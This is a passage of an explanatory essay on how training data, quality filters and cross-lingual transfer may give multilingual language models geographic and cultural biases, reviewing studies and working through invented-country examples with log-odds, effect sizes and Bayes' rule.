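# Geographic and cultural bias in multilingual language models, and dataset curation as a remedy

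## How training text becomes a judgement about a country

Geographic and cultural bias in a language model is a tendency to treat places and peoples differently when the text gives no reason to. A language model is a program that continues or answers text by predicting which words come next, and a multilingual model does this in several languages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) gives the example of a country that cannot support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof. A model should call those claims not credible whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. In practice, changing only the country's name can change the answer, and these changes tend to favour rich and Western countries.

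The problem matters in practice because organisations already use software for this kind of reading. Elbouanani and colleagues point to humanitarian monitoring, legal and diplomatic analysis, and risk scoring, where a firm could publish a good earnings report and still get a worse regulatory-risk score because of its identity. News summaries could plausibly be affected too, and a slanted adjective is harder to catch than a wrong score. But the study covered only tasks in which a model picks a label, so applying its findings to free-form text is an extrapolation.

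### From web pages to a trained model

A corpus is a large collection of text that developers use to train a model. They usually start with web pages. Common Crawl, a foundation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away, gathered 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Developers remove the pages they consider poor, add source code, mathematics and scientific papers, and now also include a lot of text written by other models. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

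Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model's parameters start as random numbers. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. According to *K2-Horizon*, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power. Many developers finish with a shorter run of the same process on more carefully chosen text, called "mid-training". For the largest model in the K2-Horizon family, this run used about 1.9 trillion tokens, after 15.1 trillion of ordinary pretraining. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate models, counts mid-training as part of pretraining and calls a model that has had only pretraining a base model.

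A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways they prefer. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Another part is closer to trial and error, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and training favours those that scored well. Pretraining could affect how a model judges a country through what the text repeats, and post-training could do so through the answers that raters and company policies reward. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes.

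### What repetition teaches

In each of two invented countries, Arvenia and Tolmark, 8 of every 100 public contracts involve a bribe, so by that measure they are equally corrupt. The corpus has 10,000 sentences about each country. Corruption comes up in 500 of the sentences about Arvenia (5%) and 3,000 of those about Tolmark (30%). The gap might exist because foreign newspapers spent years covering one spectacular trial in Tolmark.

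When two words turn up in the same sentence or document, researchers call it co-occurrence, and it is most of what a next-word predictor has to go on. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the predictor sees only the country's name and must put a probability p on the rest of the sentence mentioning corruption. Training charges it a penalty of −ln p when corruption does come up and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. If q is the share of sentences that mention corruption, the average penalty is

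L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. For Tolmark, a guess of 0.30 costs 0.61 on average. A predictor that somehow knew the bribery rate and guessed 0.08 would pay 0.82, and training would push it back up towards 0.30. For Arvenia the same pressure settles on 0.05.

So the trained predictor is six times as likely to mention corruption after "Tolmark" as after "Arvenia", and the bribery rate did not affect that difference. If Arvenia's bribery rate tripled while the newspapers printed exactly what they printed before, training would produce the same two probabilities. Those probabilities would change if the coverage changed, even if the bribery rate stayed the same.

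Frequent mentions of corruption in training text can lead a model to judge a country more harshly through the country prior, meaning what the model expects of a country from its name alone, before it reads any evidence. For example, an audit might produce a finding that is four times as likely for a clean contract as for a corrupt one. A reader who began with 5% suspicion and followed the ordinary rules of probability would end at about 1.3%, while a reader who began at 30% would end near 10% after seeing the same audit. Only overwhelming evidence, around a thousand to one, would bring their estimates practically together. A real model may not combine prior and evidence this neatly, and because it sees the whole passage, it can learn that bribery is more common in court reports than in travel guides. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly the prior affects a real model's judgements.

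The general problem is called reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes it to people leaving out what everyone knows and writing about what is unusual, so unlikely events take up more room in text than in life. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013. In their example, news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

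Earlier work found that small models amplify reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colour of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome certain kinds of it. A great deal of text implies the right colour of an object such as a banana without stating it. A country's trustworthiness is probably a harder case, because it has no single right answer and most of what text implies about it comes from the same lopsided coverage.

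*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how co-occurrence in training text relates to the way a model represents plain facts. The researchers worked mainly with OLMo, a model family whose training corpus is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, appear in the same stretch of training text. Then they measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's own step from one half to the other, such as from country to capital. A close match is a sign that the model holds the relation in an orderly form. Co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with the formula's fit, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first half alone and 0.59 for the second. In the larger OLMo model, the orderly form appeared reliably once the pairs in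 a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an OLMo model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the chance that the model recalls it. Most of the learning happened early, with English accuracy reaching roughly 80% after about an eighth of the training they followed. Both this study and the one by Merullo and colleagues covered only facts. Merullo and colleagues deliberately excluded looser associations, noting that models associate pilots with men but that "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Models may plausibly learn often-repeated reputations the way they learn often-repeated facts, but neither experiment tested this.

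### From one language into another

English dominates crawled web text. Common Crawl says its data "has always been biased towards English content". In the corpus that *K2-Horizon* documents, multilingual text makes up roughly 7% of the pretraining mix and covers 17 languages very unevenly. The developers had about 753 billion tokens of French available, but only 17 billion of Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined.

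Suppose a corpus has forty sentences about Tolmark in Malayalam and 10,000 in English. A model trained only on the Malayalam part would learn almost nothing about the country. But a multilingual model uses one set of parameters for every language, and sentences with the same meaning activate some of the same internal patterns. *I play of the cello* (2026) reviews evidence that these shared patterns may lean towards English, or towards other languages that make up much of the training text. A question about Tolmark in Malayalam may therefore draw on what the model learned from English. English coverage can also enter a corpus more directly, through text translated into languages such as Arabic or Chinese. Some of the non-English text in the *K2-Horizon* corpus consists of questions and answers that its makers generated from English web pages and then translated.

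It is unclear how much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another. In their recall study, Liu and colleagues found that OLMo could answer some questions in languages where the fact was rare, mostly because the fact was common in English. They call the effect limited, and it appeared mainly when the answer was a name from a short list, such as a continent or religion. Country names also come from a short list, so they ought to favour transfer, though the study tested recall of facts rather than opinions about countries.

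Work on social stereotypes suggests, by contrast, that much of a model's bias differs between languages. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) switched off individual internal features linked to stereotypes in three models. Only 6–18% of the features they evaluated had similar effects across languages. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write some 650,000 stories in ten languages. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two languages, although a smaller group appeared in all ten. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English with Swahili, argues that bias "transforms rather than transfers".

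Those studies are mostly about groups such as migrants, women or old people. Elbouanani and colleagues, who did test countries, found the same broad direction of bias in Chinese and Russian as in English, and attributed it to English-dominated training. Both results could be right. Every society discusses migrants and old age in its own way, but most languages have little text about most foreign countries, and a model's judgements are more likely to come from English text where local text is scarce. This explanation is a guess, and it would not cover judgements of Russia in Russian, since there is plenty of Russian text about Russia.

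### Log-odds and effect size

This research often reports preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. If a model has to choose between two countries and gives one 73% and the other 27%, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds are about +1. Zero means no preference, −1 means an equally strong preference for the other country, and +2 means a ratio of about 7.4 to 1. Tolmark's 30% against Arvenia's 5% is a ratio of 6 to 1, or log-odds of about +1.8.

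Cohen's d is an effect size: it measures how far apart two groups are, relative to the spread within them.

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Elbouanani and colleagues use the customary bands for d, in which values under 0.2 are negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and 0.8 or more large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means a country picked at random from the higher-scoring group outscores one picked at random from the lower-scoring group about 71% of the time.

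A large d can go with a tiny gap, so it helps to look at the raw gap as well. If rich countries average 0.52 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, poor ones average 0.50, and countries within each group typically differ from their group's average by only 0.01, then d is 2. That is a very large value, though hardly any single verdict would change. This happens easily when researchers first average thousands of answers per country, because averaging removes much of the spread. Elbouanani and colleagues average this way for a good reason, because with nearly two billion answers, almost any difference would otherwise be statistically significant.

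### The claim under examination

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that large datasets "encode correlations between economic development, geopolitical alignment, and normative evaluation". Geopolitical alignment is the bloc of states a country sides with, and normative evaluation is a judgement of good or bad, such as credible or lawful. In other words, praise in the training text goes disproportionately to rich countries and Western allies, which are often the same countries, and a model learns to associate wealth and allegiance with virtue. The remedy they propose is curation, the choosing and editing of training text, with an explicit effort to separate descriptive information from stereotype. For Tolmark, that would mean keeping the bribery figure but removing the extra suspicion that the trial coverage created.

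An earlier paper, *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?* (2023), also found a link to wealth. Multilingual models that turn sentences into lists of numbers ordered European countries along a dimension that correlated strongly with GDP.

Elbouanani and colleagues changed the country named in otherwise identical sentences and recorded how sixteen models' answers shifted. They did not examine a corpus, but reasoned that a pattern so consistent across models probably owes something to the training data. The inference is reasonable but loose. Models from different companies may share post-training practices as well as web pages, and a country's name can elicit real knowledge as well as prejudice. The team acknowledges that post-training can add biases and that some of the differences may reflect something like world knowledge, and it declines to attribute the country results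 to a particular training stage. The claim also combines three propositions: that the correlations exist in the text, that models learn them from it, and that editing the text would remove them. Changing country names provides evidence about only the second, and that evidence is indirect.

For many models, outsiders cannot check the training corpus. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) compared the documentation of 41 model releases with the criteria of a published transparency index. Two releases disclosed their mix of languages fully enough to pass, and three their mix of subject domains. None of the fourteen releases they class as open-source or reproducible met the language criterion, although outsiders can measure the mix in those themselves. Merullo and colleagues offer a partial workaround for text they cannot see, using the orderliness of a relation inside a model to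 estimate roughly how often a term appeared in its training text.

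## Telling facts about a country from its reputation

To remove stereotypes about a country from a corpus but keep the facts, curators have to tell the two apart. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) addresses a similar problem in fairness tests for language models, and divides the tests into three kinds according to what makes an answer right.

A descriptive test contains questions about the world as it is. One such question is whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, and Pew Research Center figures provide the answer.

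A normative test is based on how the world should be, so its makers have to choose a value and defend it. One question is whether it is more harmful to joke that Africans take out loans to buy food or to make the same joke about Europeans. Wang and colleagues count the joke about Africans as worse because it reinforces an existing stereotype about a marginalised group, but someone who doesn't share that value can reject the test.

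A correlation test measures what a model associates with a group, but it doesn't establish whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. For countries, the test might compare how a model continues "The minister from Sweden was" and "The minister from Algeria was". If "corrupt" appears more often after the second, the difference may be worth investigating, but the test provides no standard for calling it an error.

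Changing the country's name in a text can produce a descriptive, normative or correlation test. The test is close to descriptive if the passage already shows that the country can't support its funding claims. It is normative if the model is asked whether a country's invasion was justified. It is a correlation test if the model is asked to describe "a minister from Algeria" with no further detail.

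### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They attribute this partly to convenience, since it is easy to swap the group in a question and check whether the output changes. The name-swap test has the same weakness, because a model that called every claim by every country credible would pass it.

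Their own benchmark has eight scenarios with 2,000 questions each, 16,000 in all. In half of the questions the right answer picks out one group, and in the other half it treats both alike. If A is the number of right answers in the first half of a scenario, and W is the number of times the model wrongly picks out a group in the second half, the two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

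A model that gives 700 right answers and reports 300 differences that don't exist scores 0.7 on both measures, while guessing scores about a third. A model that always answers "both the same" scores zero for difference awareness.

The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on established fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

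To reduce bias, the researchers gave three of the larger models four different instructions along the lines of "please ensure your answer is unbiased," but difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on the normative questions, though some factual answers changed too. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be fair. The main exception to this decline was a set of questions about which religious groups in a given country could reasonably claim asylum in the United States. Instructions that encouraged models to identify differences also made them report more differences that didn't exist.

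None of this involved editing training text, and few of the questions were about countries. But a dataset method that simply pushes a model to treat all countries alike could plausibly do the same damage, for example by blurring real differences in income or press freedom. A remedy therefore needs to be tested for both prejudice and lost facts.

An October 2026 follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, disputes the explanation for these failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but replace a hard question (does this difference matter here, and what follows from it?) with an easy one (are both groups getting the same treatment?), which psychologists call heuristic substitution. The researchers had models first decide whether the situation warrants treating the groups differently, then answer using that decision. Across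 ten models and four scenarios, this two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario. In the seven models whose internals they examined, the researchers found sets of units linked to equal treatment, and switching these off cut accuracy on equal-treatment questions by about 35% on average.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The correct first-step answer was "different" half the time. Llama-3-8B gave that answer in about 99% of cases or more in every scenario, and a model that gives it nearly every time will identify more of the real differences. GPT-5.6 Luna answered "different" too often in one scenario (97%) and too rarely in another (11%). In two of the four scenarios, giving the models the correct first-step answer or its opposite had little effect on their final answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut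 may just have moved to the first step. They left out the descriptive questions because a wrong answer there might come from missing knowledge, so it is unclear whether the method would help with facts about countries.

### When a country's name is evidence

Judging a claim partly by the country it comes from isn't always prejudice. Suppose auditors checked years of budget claims from two finance ministries and found that 80% of country A's claims were true, compared with 40% of country B's. A reader who knows nothing else about a new claim should trust it more if it comes from country A.

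Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment once evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Country A starts with odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and B with odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. A supporting memo from the ministry might have a ratio of 2, which raises A's odds to 8 to 1 and B's to 4 to 3. A full independent audit might have a ratio of 200.

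| Evidence | Country A | Country B | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Weak (ratio 2) | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| Decisive (ratio 200) | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 1.8 |

The gap of 0.32 after weak evidence is fair if the priors are calibrated, meaning that claims with a prior of 0.8 turn out true 80% of the time. After decisive evidence, the country's name should hardly matter.

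If a text settles whether a claim is true, and a model's answer still changes noticeably when only the country's name is swapped, that is strong evidence of bias. If the text leaves the question open, the result is hard to interpret without a record of how often such claims from each country are true. The model is biased if its answers differ between countries more than the records support, or if they don't differ when the records do. The invented countries of Arvenia and Tolmark are equally corrupt, so any difference in the model's answers about them is unfair, however strong the evidence in the text.

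When results are measured in log-odds, a constant gap doesn't show that a model is ignoring the evidence, because a perfectly rational reader would have the same gap of 1.8 throughout. Tests in which the model picks a label can misrepresent the size of a gap. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.57 would probably both come out as "credible", while 0.51 and 0.49 could come out as opposite verdicts.

The record also has to be relevant to what is being judged. Ministry B's poor record with budgets is weak evidence about a hospital in the same country, and weaker evidence about a novelist. Whether it is fair to use an accurate prior is a normative question that Bayes' rule doesn't answer. A bank that charges an honest firm more because its neighbours cheat may be making a good prediction and still be treating the firm unfairly.

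### Agreement without accuracy

A widely shared reputation can be wrong. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) tested the accuracy of beliefs about personality in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*. They asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious versus calm, and compared the ratings with personality questionnaires that people in most of those cultures had filled in about themselves or someone they knew.

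Any two raters agreed only weakly, with a typical correlation of 0.17. Averages were far more stable. If single raters correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and with r = 0.17 and 81 raters, the average number per culture, R is 0.94. That matches the typical figure in the study. Another 81 students would have painted almost the same portrait. But the median correlation between these portraits and the measured traits was 0.04, which is practically nothing.

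The beliefs also exaggerated differences between cultures. Raters put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness. When people rated someone they knew, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points on the same scale. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities but nearly opposite reputations. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, later found only small differences between 22 countries in a survey of about 130,000 people.

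Researchers disagree about whether the questionnaire results should count as the facts. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* argues that people rate themselves against those around them, so a punctual person in a very punctual country may report being average. In that study, behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness correlated strongly with national reputations but not with self-reports or peer reports. Terracciano and colleagues had considered this problem and replied that questionnaire averages do vary between cultures, in ways that are consistent across methods. Allik, Realo and McCrae, three members of the 2005 team, accept in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023) that cultural differences in how people answer questionnaires will often remain a possible explanation for differences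 in scores.

The 2005 study may therefore be wrong that national reputations are unfounded. Its other lesson, that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the people who agree have all heard the same things, seems safer. A training corpus is like a huge panel of such people, and a model could learn a very consistent picture of a country from it whether or not the picture is true. The reputations may even come partly from text, since *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of tweets, links the Canadian and American stereotypes to how each country's people write. Surveys have a related limit as a check on models. Wang (2026) points out in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that a model's match with national averages could come from measured attitudes or from what people say about the country.

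### Hard cases

"North Korean official statistics are unreliable" is a claim about a source that people can in principle check, even though it may sound like a slur. An outsider could compare a published trade figure with the trading partner's customs records, though a harvest figure would be harder to check. If the claim holds up, a model is right to give less weight to a figure supported only by the government's word. It would be wrong to do the same with a figure that independent inspectors had confirmed, or with a North Korean refugee's account of her village.

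Distrust of a government can also bias experts' judgments of fact. In *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?*, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006) surveyed over 35,000 residents of the main cities of eight African countries about bribes they had faced in the past year. They also asked 350 experts, including researchers, officials and development workers, to guess the residents' answers. The experts greatly overestimated how much bribery the residents had reported, and their ranking of the countries was unrelated to the residents' experience.

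Togo had an authoritarian government but the lowest reported rate of petty corruption of the eight countries. Its residents freely criticised the government in other answers, which makes fear a less likely explanation for the low rate. Fewer than 10% said democracy worked well in Togo, against an average of 61% across the surveys. The experts, by contrast, seemed to form one overall opinion of how a country was run and apply it to everything.

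"Scandinavia is well governed" combines measurements with a value judgment. *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) uses a World Bank survey from around 2000 in which Swedish firms put typical bribes at 0% of revenue, compared with 7.9% in Georgia and an average of 2.8% across 58 countries. Someone who wants low taxes and a small state could accept every such figure and still disagree that Scandinavia is governed well. The phrase can also lead a model to dismiss documented misconduct in a Danish ministry, which is the same mistake as dismissing a confirmed North Korean figure because of that country's reputation.

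Fact and reputation are harder to tell apart in a governance index built from expert opinion, because the index looks like a measurement. Donchev and Ujhelyi compared such indices with a United Nations survey that asked people whether an official had sought a bribe from them in the past year. Latvia and Ukraine had almost identical rates of reported bribe requests, yet Ukraine scored nearly a standard deviation worse on the World Bank's index. Most of the difference was associated with Latvia's higher income, larger Protestant population and smaller reliance on natural resource exports. Across countries, after controlling for such characteristics, the researchers found that experience of bribery had little detectable effect on the index.

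Some of that could be rational. If rich countries have less bribery, an expert with little direct experience of a rich country should expect less of it there. Donchev and Ujhelyi therefore checked which characteristics predicted the experience of bribery itself, and only income per head was a robust predictor. Protestant tradition improved a country's reputation but didn't reliably predict its bribery rate. The experts may still know about things that household surveys miss, such as rigged contracts or ministers who steal. The researchers got similar results with bribes paid by firms, but those don't cover every kind of high-level corruption.

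That Ukraine scored worse than Latvia on the World Bank's index is a fact about the index, and it doesn't establish that Ukrainian officials take more bribes than Latvian ones. Other indices that give the same ranking add less support than they appear to, because the experts behind them may share the same assumptions. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud make this point about treating agreement between indices as proof that they work.

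### Whether any line is neutral

A critic could say that these distinctions only move the bias to an earlier step, the choice of what to measure. A survey of bribe requests, for example, will make a country with underpaid police look worse than one where companies buy influence legally. The political scientist Ang (2024) argues that conventional corruption rankings treat corruption as a single quantity and miss the forms it takes in rich countries, which people tend to consider above reproach.

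Even the descriptive questions of Wang and colleagues involve judgement. Their asylum answers depend on American law, a scholarly database of religious discrimination, and a threshold they chose themselves, under which a group qualifies if at least two of 36 kinds of government discrimination have the most severe rating. They acknowledge that half of their scenarios are specific to the United States and that the rest probably reflect Western norms.

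Many sentences are easy to classify as fact or reputation, although the objection is right that nobody can draw the line without making choices. Someone with access to the contracts could check the claim that "Eight in every hundred Tolmark contracts involve a bribe", but nobody could check "Tolmarkers are crooks by nature". People with very different politics would probably sort those two the same way. For sentences in between, such as an index score, an editor can keep the claim and attach its source, date and method, so that a reader or a model could treat it as somebody's assessment. Measuring how often annotators from different countries agree when they mark generalising sentences would show how many are disputed.

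A more serious difficulty is that a misleading reputation can consist entirely of true sentences. The sentences that connect Tolmark with corruption might all be accurate reports of its one spectacular trial. An editor who checked them one at a time would have no reason to remove any, and the model would still learn an exaggerated link. The error would be in how much of the text about Tolmark concerns corruption, so finding it requires counting what the whole corpus contains about each country.

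## What the training text contains, country by country

A web page can come from one country and be about another. When a British newspaper reports on the Tolmark trial, the corpus gains text about Tolmark that was written elsewhere. Most audits of training text measure either where pages come from or which countries they mention. Very few measure whether pages describe those countries favourably, although the claim about wealth and virtue depends on this.

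### Where the text comes from

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to label pages by origin. It covers FineWeb, an open corpus of English text that the company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its companion for other languages. The team looked for clues in the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents, such as a .jp ending or a locale setting, but could assign a country to only 25.6% of them, partly because a .com address could belong to anyone. Even the labels the team trusted most matched the country declared in the page's own code only 41% of the time.

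The largest combination of language and country was English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents. Chichewa from Malawi had 546 documents. Britain probably ranks above the United States only because British sites often use .uk, while American ones mostly use .com.

Many of the smaller collections depend on a handful of publishers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that a single website supplied over half of the documents in about a third of the 5,954 combinations they examined more closely. They also found that the dominant publisher is sometimes a government, with state media supplying 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2.

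Spelling is another clue to where text comes from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and compared their frequencies in six pretraining corpora. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books, and the American share of vocabulary from 61% to 75%. All 21 post-training datasets they checked also favoured American forms. The choice of sources is one likely reason. The widely used English corpus C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

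India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British spelling, so the remaining quarter or so of spellings comes from writers across much of the English-speaking world. But spelling is only a rough guide to a writer's country, and it doesn't show which country the writer was discussing.

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) records both who made a dataset and whom it represents. Its 13,462 records describe datasets from research papers, which are usually much smaller and narrower in purpose than pretraining corpora. The researchers could firmly establish the represented country for only 18% of the records. Among these, the United States, China, India, Britain and Germany accounted for 36% of links between a dataset and a country, while 39 of 197 countries had none. High-income countries typically had far more datasets than the rest.

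For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, foreign institutions also produced most of the datasets about the country. Egyptian institutions took part in only 11% of the datasets about Egypt, while Chinese institutions took part in 75% of those about China. If web text follows the same pattern, foreigners wrote much of the training text about poorer countries. Combining the FineWeb origin labels with a count of the countries each page mentions could test this.

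### Which countries it mentions

Mentions of nationalities are just as uneven. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) counted sentences naming 30 nationalities and ethnic groups in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which Google used to train its 2018 model BERT. About 1.55 million sentences contained "American", 214,000 "Irish" and 25,000 "Nigerian", although Nigeria has roughly forty times as many people as Ireland.

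Countries with larger economies tend to account for more of the image captions in training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu, Bahl and colleagues studied three large English-language collections. They found that the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions they could link to a country, and all of Africa for 3.8%. A country's share of captions had a correlation of 0.82 with its gross domestic product (GDP). In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), Nayeem and Rafiei found an average correlation of 0.78 across five collections.

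These figures use total GDP, so a poor country with a huge population can rank above a small rich one. They also measure how often the text mentions a country, not how favorably, so a country could appear in millions of sentences that are mostly about its wars.

### How a quality filter scores a page

Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers leave most of the selection to software. One common quality filter is a classifier that learns to tell "good" text from ordinary web text. Its makers pick a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users linked to, and a random sample of the web. Training gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of the reference collection and negative if it is more typical of the random pages. To score a new page, a simple version of the filter adds up the weights of the page's words and converts the total s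 into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the weights are +0.9 for "parliament", +0.7 for "according", −0.6 for "cheap", −0.8 for "delivery" and −0.6 for "bulk". A Tolmark news page containing the first three words totals 1.0 and scores 0.73. A Tolmark wholesaler's page containing the last three totals −2.0 and scores 0.12. A cut-off of 0.25, which the open corpus RedPajama used, would keep only the news page. Other developers select pages at random, with a higher chance of keeping those with higher scores.

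The score doesn't depend on whether a page is accurate. The filter can also treat countries differently without any information about a page's country, because people in different places write about different topics and use different words.

### What filters remove by region

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to American high school newspapers. As *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results, the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if the school was in a wealthier, more educated or urban area.

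*AboutMe* covers the whole world, but only pages in English. It collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creators, and used the place names on those pages to assign a country to 6.5 million of the sites. In a check by hand, 91% of these labels were correct. The study then ran a random page from each site through ten filters. Five compared the page with reference text, one applied fixed rules, and four checked whether the page was in English.

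The fixed rules, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, cover features such as length, repetition and symbols. They removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia, and 29% from South-eastern Asia, Western Asia and Northern Africa. They removed 26% from Northern and Western Europe, Northern America and Central Asia. The rules therefore kept 74% of Northern Europe's pages and 69% of Eastern Asia's, which shrinks Eastern Asia's share relative to Northern Europe's by about 7%. That is small compared with the gaps in how much text each region had before filtering.

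Checks for English produced a larger relative gap. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Foreign names sometimes led the software to mistake English for another language, and some pages really were in two languages. Many East Asian sites sell equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere, but Asia still had the lowest scores on the language checks after the researchers controlled for topic.

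Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its GDP. The regional figures fit that result, with Central Asia losing as few pages to the Gopher rules as Northern America, and the region that includes Japan and South Korea losing the most. The finding is compatible with the school newspaper study, since rich and poor districts within one country can differ in ways that rich and poor countries' English websites don't. But it makes it less likely that these filters favour rich countries by deleting more pages from poor ones. The team tested each filter separately, though, and small gaps could add up when developers apply several in a row.

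Filters may affect reputations more through the topics they select. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, the filter trained on Reddit links kept 32% of those from news and media sites, about three times the average. Such a filter would increase the share of text that mentions Tolmark because of its trial and reduce the share from Tolmark plumbers or estate agents. The study measured where pages came from, so it can't confirm this.

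Many newer filters use a language model to grade pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes this method for FineWeb-Edu, an "educational" selection from FineWeb. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded sample pages from 0 to 5, and a classifier learned to predict the grades. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 cuts FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

This kind of filter also selects for traits unrelated to accuracy. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, so a page just below the cut-off could pass on style alone. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 quality filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language.

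Methods for filtering text outside English vary. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred system, gives an example of a good Arabic article that fails a filtering rule from C4. Its developers trained their own classifier to identify educational Arabic text, with an accuracy of about 70%. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports keeping the top-scoring 10% or 33% of pages in 20 large languages and sampling pages in the other languages at random. Any slant in the quality scores would therefore affect the selection of Arabic and Russian text but not Hausa.

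Regional removal rates like those in *AboutMe* are hard to find for these newer filters. A language model that grades pages may also have its own bias by country, and score a school history of Algeria differently from an equally good one of Sweden. Changing the country names in a sample of pages and scoring them again would be an easy way to test for this bias.

### From counts to output

Even an accurate count of a corpus does not show what a model does with it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to trace a model's associations back to individual documents. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture probably eats or wears, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. They then searched OLMo's public training corpus, Dolma, for every food and garment the model had named.

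Suppose the model says that a Japanese neighbour wears a kimono. A document counts as support for that link if "kimono" and Japan appear within 2,048 tokens of each other and the document is mainly about Japan. The test for the second condition is

log₂(mentions of Japan / mentions of all other cultures).

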